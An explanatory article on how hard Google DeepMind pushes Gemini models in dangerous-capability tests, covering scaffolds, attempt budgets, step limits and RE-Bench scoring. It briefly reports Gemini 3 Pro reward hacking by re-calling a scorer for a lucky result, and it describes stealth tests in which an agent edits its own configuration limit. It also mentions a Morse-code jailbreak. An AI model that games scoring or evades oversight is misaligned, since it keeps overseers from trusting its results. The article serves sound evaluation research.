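# How hard Google DeepMind tries to draw out dangerous capabilities in its model tests, and whether the results are too low

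## What elicitation is, and what Google DeepMind's test results decide

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models. Before Google releases a new top-end Gemini model, testers check whether it could help someone make a weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether it could speed up AI research or escape human control. Google uses the results to decide whether the model needs extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, now in version 3.1, sets out the rules for this process.

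The main problem with such tests is that a failure proves much less than a success. A model that breaks into a test computer can break into that kind of computer, but a model that fails has shown only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. It may lack the skill, or it might have succeeded on the tenth try, with a better tool for reading files, or if its training had not taught it to refuse anything that looks like hacking.

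### How a test can miss an ability

Many of the hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in computer security. An organizer hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the player wins by finding it. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, from the Gemini 1.5 era, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described these challenges as toy problems that people design mainly for fun and practice.

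A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't play. Testers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software, called a scaffold or harness, that takes each command the model writes, runs it on a real machine and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model finds the flag or runs out of budget. A scaffold may also keep notes for the model, prompt it to plan, or trim old output when the text grows too long. The scaffold affects the score even though it isn't part of the model. If it trims away a clue the model needs, the model scores zero for a reason unrelated to its hacking skill.

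Testers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples or tasks. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or to stop refusing requests.

Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's full capabilities, including prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts, longer runs and fine-tuning. Under-elicitation means the model scores lower in testing than it could with the effort a real user or attacker could put in.

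Phuong gave a rough idea of how much this can matter. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months and scored about 20% higher on most of the company's dangerous-capability tests. Then the team began deliberately pushing the scores higher, and within a few weeks it got roughly another 30%. So a few weeks of trying harder moved the numbers more than a change of model had. (These are round figures from a talk about models that are long obsolete, and Phuong gave no breakdown by test.)

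*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its safety plans, cites a more extreme case. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand raised scores on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

### What the score stands for

"Capability" can mean at least three scores here. The first is the score the testers got. The second is the score a determined, well-funded user could get from the same model today. The third is the score people will get from it later, with scaffolds and prompting tricks that nobody has invented yet. The scores normally rise in that order. Under-elicitation is the gap between the first and the second.

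It's unfair to blame testers for not using tools that don't exist yet. But how a model would score with future tools still matters, because a released model stays in use while the tools around it improve. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, can also keep them and use them with those better tools.

Google DeepMind's researchers mainly try to estimate what a determined user could get from a model today. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation as finding the score people could likely get from the model with a degree of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out", such as fine-tuning, better prompting or more computing time. The researchers want testers to use a model whose safeguards do not hold it back, because anyone with access to the weights can easily fine-tune away its refusals.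 This can produce a higher score than an ordinary customer could get, which is intended because the score should be an upper bound on the risk.

They also concede that elicitation has no natural stopping point, since some further trick will always raise the score. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort than a likely attacker would. They call this "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort, and leave open how much effort is right.

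### The Frontier Safety Framework

Version 3.1 of the FSF is dated April 17, 2026, and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google built it around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so.

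Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm, and Google scales down its response accordingly.

The four risk domains contain five CCLs and two TCLs. The CBRN domain covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "ML R&D and misalignment" domain covers models that speed up machine learning research and models that act against their developers' intentions. Several levels depend on uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. For the misuse levels, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

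| Risk domain | Critical Capability Levels | Tracked Capability Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Uplift to the same actors that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Ability to shift beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |
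| ML R&D and misalignment | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: the model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Stealth and situational awareness: the model understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |

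These definitions leave a lot to judgment. A team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, pointed out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The writer also found the stealth level notably vague and could not tell which tests would show whether a model had reached it.

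Google runs early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to any of these levels. For each CCL, it sets an alert threshold slightly below the level. This is typically a test score, though under version 3.1 expert opinion and other evidence can also count toward it. Google needs this margin because it runs full tests only at intervals, and a model that crosses the alert threshold may reach the CCL before the next round. When a model crosses the threshold, Google looks more closely and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. A TCL, by contrast, marks a level of danger that already calls for assessment and mitigation, whether or not the model is approaching a more dangerous level.

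In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data and algorithmic progress) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 no longer gives these intervals. Google now commits to a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and to another for a later version if that version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

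Because that trigger is a change in the model, a much better scaffold that outsiders build around an unchanged model would not by itself lead to a new assessment. However, Google does list monitoring after release among its sources of evidence.

The people who do this work may no longer be part of Google DeepMind. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move to Google's public policy and government relations division in September 2026.

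### What Google has written about elicitation

The wording has changed over the four versions, and not all in one direction. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Google made elicitation part of the definition of a model's capabilities by including whatever results from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Under future work, Google said it was equipping its testers with state-of-the-art techniques "to ensure we are not underestimating the capability of our models".

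By version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, a statement of intent had replaced the definition: "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". The stated purpose was to make the tests more likely to also cover the systems people would probably build with the model. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, repeats this sentence word for word.

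Version 3.1 changes the wording to "we seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, not during training, so Google's list now includes longer thinking and longer runs. Google also dropped the hedge "to make it more likely" and tied the choice of augmentations to the specific threats it has identified.

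The wording of version 3.1 is a modest improvement on 3.0, but it's harder to say whether it improves on the 2024 version. "Appropriate" is weaker than "any reasonably foreseeable" and leaves Google to decide what qualifies. The sentence also no longer mentions fine-tuning, which Google named in 2024, though "other augmentations" could include it.

None of these passages commits Google to matching the effort of an attacker. The closest is a note on ML R&D in versions 3.0 and 3.1, where Google grants that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than Google puts into assessing risk. Google concludes that this calls for "conservatism in the form of evaluations", without saying how much. The note makes an exception for ML R&D because Google does not expect anyone to work much harder at AI research than it does. Google may therefore use its own experience of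 being sped up by AI as evidence alongside the tests. That seems reasonable for AI research, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to weapons or hacking, where the people to worry about are outside the company.

Some competitors' policies have been more specific. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* when Google's version 3.0 was current. At that time, Anthropic's policy tied its testing to the resources of realistic attackers, and OpenAI's called for the best scaffolds available. But a policy is weak evidence of what testers do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on elicitation, and its cyber and manipulation assessments each have another.

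### What a wrong result costs

Under version 3.1, a model that reaches no CCL or TCL counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Google reasons that such a model should be unable to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning one that depends on a claim about what the model cannot do.

Negative claims depend on elicitation far more than positive ones do. To show that a model can do something, testers need only one setup in which it succeeds, even if their tools are poor. To show that it can't, they need every setup within an attacker's reach to fail, and they will have tried only a handful. If the tools were poor, a failure shows hardly anything about what the model can do. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI testing, treats a capability claim that comes without its elicitation setup as a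 claim about a testing configuration.

A success can also mislead, because the solution to a challenge may have leaked into the training data or the exercise may be much easier than a real target. More elicitation won't fix these faults in the task, so a score can be too high as well as too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate risk, partly because they usually examine one AI tool at a time, while real projects might combine several.

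The common advice is to read an elicitation score as a minimum. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same reading, with conservative safety margins added. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, saying that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. Its example is a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after the model's release. This was a failure of the model's refusals, but testers missed it because none of them had tried Morse code, and elicitation can miss a capability in the same way.

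If the result is too low, Google may release a dangerous model without the measures that reaching a CCL would have triggered, such as a reviewed safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and tighter protection of the weights against theft. The model would still have the safeguards that Google applies to all its models, but nobody would have designed or tested them against the ability that the evaluation missed.

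A result that is too high costs money and withholds useful abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind researchers, says that mitigations are often costly and can restrict beneficial uses or slow a release. Dangerous skills also tend to overlap with useful ones, so blocking help with hacking hinders people who defend networks. On September 30, 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That caution kept the public from using the model, though it may still have been justified.

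A false alarm is also easier to catch than a missed danger. When a model scores above the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely, with outside experts if needed, and has a fair chance of finding the error. A score below the threshold prompts no such review. Google may still learn of the mistake from outside testers or from monitoring after release, but by then people who would misuse the model could already have access to it.

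## The scaffolds and tools given to Gemini in agent tests

Google DeepMind has run agent tests on Gemini since the first generation, Gemini 1.0. Testers gave those models capture-the-flag challenges and a Bash shell for typing commands into a Linux machine. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), the largest model, Ultra, could solve various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. That result is hard to interpret because a scaffold can help a model plan and keep track of a long search.

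### The 2024 pilot

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, March 2024) presented a fuller set of tests, piloted on Gemini 1.0. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether an agent could acquire resources and improve itself), self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

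In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected to its mention of "minimal" scaffolding. The critic argued that testing a model this way shows only what it can do with minimal scaffolding, and that a proper test would use the tools the model will have when the outcome matters. One of the paper's authors, speaking personally, replied that the phrase applied only to the persuasion tests, and that the other tests used a fair amount of scaffolding, which the models needed to operate a terminal or a browser. The author added that elicitation, including scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for particular tasks, was a priority for future work.

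The reply corrects the critic's facts but doesn't really answer the objection. Software that connects a model to a terminal makes the test possible, but it may still be far from the best software for it.

The critic also noticed that Ultra did worse than the smaller Pro model on many tasks. When a weaker model beats a stronger one, the score probably reflects something other than ability. The author thought so too, at least for persuasion. In one test the model had to get a person to click a link, and repeating the request worked surprisingly well. The author guessed that Pro and Ultra differed in habits like this more or less at random, and that Ultra may have lost points by being subtler. If so, an instruction to keep asking might have raised Ultra's score with almost no effort.

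Pro did better on four of the nine self-proliferation tasks. Both models were extremely far from solving any of those four, and the author thought the differences were probably smaller than the noise. Another participant wanted the team to instead build the best scaffold it could, or fine-tune a model on its own successes and failures, to find out what was possible.

### The hacking harness for Gemini 3 Pro

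Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a much more developed setup. The hacking tests come from Google's "key skills benchmark", which covers reconnaissance, building and using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Version 1 has 50 challenges, 12 of which are hard. Each of the 50 tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Version 2 has 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. The agent might have to scout a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and break into another.

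Google's harness is a custom controller that takes the model through the same routine at every step. The model must synthesize what it has just observed, check whether its strategy still makes sense, and then make one tool call, such as a Bash command, which the controller executes. If the call is malformed, the controller sends back the error message so the model can correct it. The step fails if the fifth attempt is also malformed.

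Each part of this routine guards against a familiar way for agents to fail. An agent that doesn't stop to review its observations can overlook a password that it has already printed to the screen. One that never reviews its strategy can spend its whole budget on a dead end. The retries keep a missing bracket from counting as a lack of hacking skill. (They happen within a single step and are separate from the attempts, each of which is a fresh start on the whole challenge. Gemini 3 Pro got 75 of those.)

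The tools depended on the operating system and on the model:

| Type of challenge | Tools for all tested models | Tools added for Gemini 3 Pro only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | PowerShell | Python, web search |
| Linux | Bash, Python | Reader for long files, web search |

These additions could matter a good deal. A file reader that opens long logs or source files in pieces keeps them from crowding out the other text a model is working with. With Python on Windows, the model can write scripts in a language it was probably trained on far more than PowerShell. Web search lets it look up how a piece of software works or how a known flaw behaves instead of relying on memory. The older Gemini models were tested without web search, a handicap few real users would share, since any real attacker has a search engine.

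Google acknowledges that the new tools, extra attempts and longer step limits prevent a strict comparison with earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6, and some of that gain may come from the changed setup. Google could have separated the effect of the setup from that of the model by running Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools, or Gemini 3 Pro with the old ones, but it reports neither. It says it prioritizes measuring the newest models accurately over keeping the tests consistent over time, because older models are further from the critical thresholds.

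That seems like the right priority for a release decision, which depends on what the new model can do. But it makes the trend between models harder to read. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next release, calls the margin between the alert threshold and the CCL a "safety buffer". To size that buffer, Google needs to estimate how fast abilities grow between rounds of tests. If the new tools helped, the published scores exaggerate that growth, which errs on the side of caution, but it also means the older scores were too low.

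An outsider still can't judge how good the harness is. Google doesn't publish the prompts, list the hacking software installed on the test machines or explain what the controller does when the record of a long attempt exceeds the model's memory. It also publishes no comparison of the same model with and without the forced reasoning stages, so readers can't tell how much those stages help.

To find failures caused by the test setup, Google's staff sampled transcripts in every risk domain and checked them by hand and with Gemini's help. In the agent tests, the automated check covered 12 kinds of failure, including faulty tool calls and error messages from the test environment. Google doesn't say how many such failures it found or whether it reran the affected attempts.

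The tests for stealth and situational awareness used scaffolds that prompt the model to reason step by step and reflect, and Gemini 3 Pro had 50 attempts. Some of these tests involve the scaffold itself. In "Max Tokens", the task requires a longer answer than the agent's own configuration file lets it write at a time, so the agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and edits the file. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded almost every time on "Max Tokens" and two others that no earlier model had solved consistently.

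### RE-Bench, the test of AI research skill

To test machine learning research, Google used RE-Bench, an existing set of seven research engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each task takes a skilled person several hours. The agent might have to make a training script run faster or work out how a model's performance changes with scale. Google treats the score as a direct measure of how well a model can automate such work, and as an early indicator of whether the model could speed up AI research in general.

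Google ran five of the seven tasks. It left out "Finetune GPT-2 for QA" and "Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest" because they need internet access. In the same document, Google describes a web search tool for its hacking agent, but it doesn't explain why it couldn't provide internet access for these two tasks. Leaving them out could have raised or lowered the average.

Google used METR's "Modular" scaffold with minimal changes. It modeled an agent with 32 hours for each task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Four eight-hour attempts would take the same total time and might work better for tasks that reward slow, cumulative work, but Google reports only the two-hour split.

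To calculate a score, Google ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs from those 24, and took the best score in each sample. This method, called bootstrapping, gives a range of plausible best-of-16 scores.

The best few runs largely determine the result. If the same run can be drawn more than once, as in ordinary bootstrapping, a sample of 16 has about a 49% chance of including the single best of the 24 runs (1 − (23/24)^16) and about an 88% chance of including at least one of the three best (1 − (21/24)^16). So a model that usually fails but occasionally does something brilliant gets a high score. A test for dangerous ability should allow this, because a person using the model could also run it 16 times and keep the best result.

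But they could do so only if they could tell which result was best. In one task, "Scaling Law Experiment", the agent never sees its score, so it has no basis for picking the best run. For that task, Google used the average of the runs instead of the maximum, which seems fair.

Taking the maximum also rewards luck. In one RE-Bench transcript that Google quotes as an example of reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the task's designers did not intend), Gemini 3 Pro noted that it had just enough time to call the scoring tool once more and perhaps get a low error by luck. If it does this across 16 attempts, some of the final score may be noise.

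Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on "Scaling Law Experiment" and "Optimize LLM Foundry", and about the same on the rest. Google judged the overall score to be "substantially below" the alert threshold. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported average scores on a scale where 1 is a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power for reasoning. On "Optimize LLM Foundry", Gemini 3.1 Pro in this mode cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

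Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold, this time without the word "substantially". The threshold must therefore be above 1.27. That is defensible, since beating a reference solution on a handful of well-defined tasks is much less than doing all the work of a research team. But Google's reasoning about acceleration relied on the claim that a model is unlikely to speed up AI research meaningfully "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low", and an average above the human solution is not low in any ordinary sense.

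The benchmark may also be close to saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published run logs and scores each result as a pass or a fail, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 97%, up from 62% for Opus 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with Google's scores, but they show that by early 2026 at least one competing model passed nearly everything in the suite by METR's standard.

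The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card doesn't describe a scaffold and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that Google had run the safety tests but published only a quick summary. The complaint is fair about elicitation, because a reader can't tell whether the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 came from a better model, Deep Think or a change in the setup.

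### Whether an old scaffold holds a new model back

The Modular scaffold dates from the original RE-Bench study in 2024, and Google used it almost unchanged on a model from November 2025. Between those dates, AI companies put a great deal of work into programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Google had adapted its hacking harness to the new model, which made those results less comparable, but for RE-Bench it stayed close to the published method. This keeps its RE-Bench scores comparable with the original human results but could give the model too little help.

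The best evidence on whether simple scaffolds hold models back comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). People had often objected that METR's own scaffolds must do this, so METR compared them with the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. METR describes Modular, one of its scaffolds, as very similar to ReAct, a basic loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The comparison measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time.

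Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of METR's resamples of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, suspecting that it needed more, but the preliminary result barely changed.

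One likely reason is that these products are designed to work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there. METR says that its versions of both products were rough and that better prompting might have helped moderately. It also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and it rescored them.

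*ResearchGym* (2026) is closer in subject to RE-Bench because its tasks come from AI research. Claude Code and Codex managed context and tools better than the benchmark's own scaffold, but overall performance and the main bottlenecks were similar.

In other comparisons, though, models did better with their developer's own software. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models METR had tested, scored 20.5% higher with Anthropic's agent software than with a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Google DeepMind lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% with a common harness and 77.3% with Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. Much of hacking is work in a terminal, so this gap is more worrying for the key skills benchmark than for RE-Bench. Google's table has no second harness for Gemini.

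The limited evidence on Gemini itself suggests that scaffolds have smaller effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares scores on a standard programming benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% of the problems with an outside scaffold and 76.2% in Google's own testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. These figures are not enough to conclude that better models need less help.

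*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested that idea and found that it does not hold as a general rule. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. The study ran five models in three scaffolds and registered its predictions in advance, including that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold alone changed its accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. But on those questions, a multi-agent scaffold outperformed plain ReAct only for Anthropic's models, not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Evidence from Claude is therefore a poor guide to how much a scaffold helps Gemini, whether it shows a large effect or a small one.

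Scaffolds with similar average scores can also fail on different tasks, which matters more for danger tests than for ordinary benchmarks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found this on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, even when the scaffolds used the same model. The scaffolds also changed how the model worked. Claude Opus 4.6 got 31% of its answers by looking at a rendered figure in one scaffold and 3% in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score, and recommends testing each model in several scaffolds.

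In Google's hacking tests, a challenge counts as solved if a single attempt succeeds. A second harness that was no better on average could therefore add solved challenges if it failed on different ones. Google describes only one harness for these tests. Running half of the attempts in a different harness would require little beyond the work of building it, and Google would probably learn more from that than from another few dozen attempts in the same one.

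Modular probably didn't lower Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench scores much. METR's comparison and *ResearchGym* are the closest matches, and both found that more elaborate scaffolds helped little. The evidence is indirect, though, because neither METR's comparison nor any of the other studies ran Gemini on RE-Bench in two scaffolds. Google could settle the matter with 24 two-hour runs on each of five tasks, which would take at most 240 hours of running time. The obvious second scaffold would be the one Google's own researchers use every day, since Google expects hardly anyone to put more effort into AI research than it does.

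### Gemini 4 Argon

Google gives elicitation more prominence in the Gemini 4 Argon report than in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where it put the details of the hacking harness in an appendix. The general section on elicitation comes before the individual risk assessments and, like the one on hacking, is about a page long. Argon is no longer the newest Gemini model, because Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

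## Attempts, steps and tokens: how the sampling budget changes a score

A model's score also depends on how long testers let it keep trying. The same model in the same scaffold can fail a hacking challenge in ten short attempts but solve it in a hundred long ones. Testers can set this budget in attempts, steps (one tool call each) or tokens (the words and parts of words the model reads and writes).

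### One success in N attempts

In the key skills benchmark, Google counts a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of N attempts captures the flag. N has varied widely between models:

| Model | Attempts per challenge (N) | Steps per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on the rest | 40 |
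| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | More than 40, but Google gives no number |

Google says it raised the number of attempts (N) for newer models to get a better signal on tasks that models rarely solve. N did rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, but Gemini 3 Pro got fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro or 2.5 Flash. Google also lists larger attempt budgets among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages over earlier models, which is true only compared with Gemini 2.0 and Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while 2.5 Pro did much worse with a third more attempts. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the improvement, and the remaining explanations are the new tools, the longer runs and the model itself.

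The rule also gives a model that solves a challenge in all 75 attempts the same credit as one that solves it once. Google says the tests are meant to show how much the model would cut the cost of a serious attack, and that difference matters a great deal for this purpose. But Google publishes only the fraction of challenges the model solved, not how often it solved each one.

### What 75 failures can rule out

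Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of seeing at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a model that solves a challenge 1% of the time, 75 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^75, or about 47%. The test detects the ability the other 53% of the time. The same calculation for other rates and budgets gives:

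| True success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 53% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 31% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 18% | 63% |

The 0.5% row is the most worrying because a test with 75 attempts will miss an ability that succeeds this rarely about 69% of the time, while an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will almost surely succeed.

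The same formula can show how high a model's success rate could be even if every attempt failed. If a model fails 75 times out of 75, its highest plausible success rate is the one at which this would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^75 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3.9%. (This 95% bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) The bound is 1.5% after 200 failures but 26% after ten, so a Gemini 2.0 model that failed a challenge in all ten attempts might have been able to solve it one time in four.

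Combining failures across several challenges gives a tighter limit on the average success rate than on the rate for any one challenge. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 whole-attack challenges. If it had 75 attempts at each, its average success rate across them is probably below about 0.3%, though its rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3.9%.

Testers need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. That probably isn't very expensive. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, an AI security company. Runs of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, 300 attempts at each of Google's 12 hard challenges would cost $36,000. An attacker with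 a 0.5% success rate would pay about $2,000 per success. These figures are for AISI's tasks and the models it ran, so they give only a rough idea of the cost for Gemini.

Google could also use its existing attempts better. Once the model has solved a challenge, more attempts can't change that result, so Google could move what remains of the 75 to challenges the model hasn't solved yet. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool based on a similar idea, which keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

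Seventy-five attempts is a lot by the standards of the field. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI repeated most tasks ten times per model, and it acknowledges there that it may underestimate the most that models can do. Ten runs give a rough average success rate, which is what AISI mostly reports, but they would usually show no successes on a task that the model completes 1% of the time.

### Attempts that share a flaw

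The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Google's attempts are fresh starts, so one can't directly influence another. But they share a harness, a set of tools and a prompt, and a fault in any of these affects all 75 attempts. If there is a 50% chance that a broken tool makes a challenge impossible, no number of attempts can raise the chance of detecting the ability above 50%. The 3.9% bound therefore applies to Gemini 3 Pro in Google's setup, and the model could succeed much more often in a better one.

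A human attacker can also learn between attempts. After watching the first 50 attempts fail, they can install a missing tool or tell the model to stop trying the approach that keeps failing. The formula then underestimates the attacker's chances, provided the target allows that many attempts.

### When the best of N flatters a model

Many targets don't. Failing a capture-the-flag challenge costs nothing, while a failed attack on a real network may alert the people defending it. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. If d is that chance, the probability of ever getting in is

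p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 1% and d = 5%, this is about 17%, no matter how many attempts the attacker planned. In the lab, the same model would pass a 75-attempt test 53% of the time and a 1,000-attempt test almost every time.

The best-of-N score exaggerates the danger most when the target is a particular, well-watched network and the attacker can't rehearse. Criminals who don't care which company they rob can move on to another after being shut out. An attacker who can get a copy of the target's software can practice on it in private and make only the final attempt on the real network.

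It also exaggerates when the user can't tell which attempt worked. In hacking this is seldom a problem, since an attacker who has gained control of a machine will usually know it. A set of laboratory instructions is different. If one of 75 versions is right, a novice may have no way to pick it out. (Google's exception to best-of-16 scoring in RE-Bench rests on the same point.)

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps a model to be told whether its answers are right. The AISI team let models submit many answers in a single run and credited any correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, further submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain is generous,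 because any correct answer counted. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Why more attempts can't replace longer runs

Google stopped every attempt by its earlier models after 40 steps. An attack with four stages, each taking at least 15 commands, would need at least 60 commands, so a model under that limit could never complete it, however many attempts it got. Two hundred attempts would allow 8,000 commands in total, but each attempt would start again from outside the network and end after at most 40 commands.

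A step limit can also lower the score when the task can be finished within it. Some attempts take a wrong turn, recover and would succeed with more steps, but the limit makes them count as failures. So p depends on the step limit as well as on the model.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from AISI, shows that a token cap lowered GPT-5.5's score on a suite of narrow hacking tasks. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI keeps this low cap so that it can compare models over time, but says that it understates what the newest ones can do.

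Forty steps is short by current standards, though Google used that limit on models that are now old. Irregular gave its agents 1,000 turns in the study with AISI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, allows 500 rounds on its task of spreading through a network after a break-in. It instructs the agent in its prompt to use as many rounds as possible, which may keep it from giving up early. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), by contrast, the agents don't know their cost or token limit. Google doesn't say whether Gemini knew how many steps it had.

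Readers could judge whether Google's old limit of 40 steps was too low if they knew at which step each successful attempt finished. If nearly all of them captured the flag by step 25, the limit barely lowered the score. If many did so between steps 35 and 40, other attempts were probably about to succeed when the harness stopped them. Google would have this information in its transcripts.

### AISI's long runs

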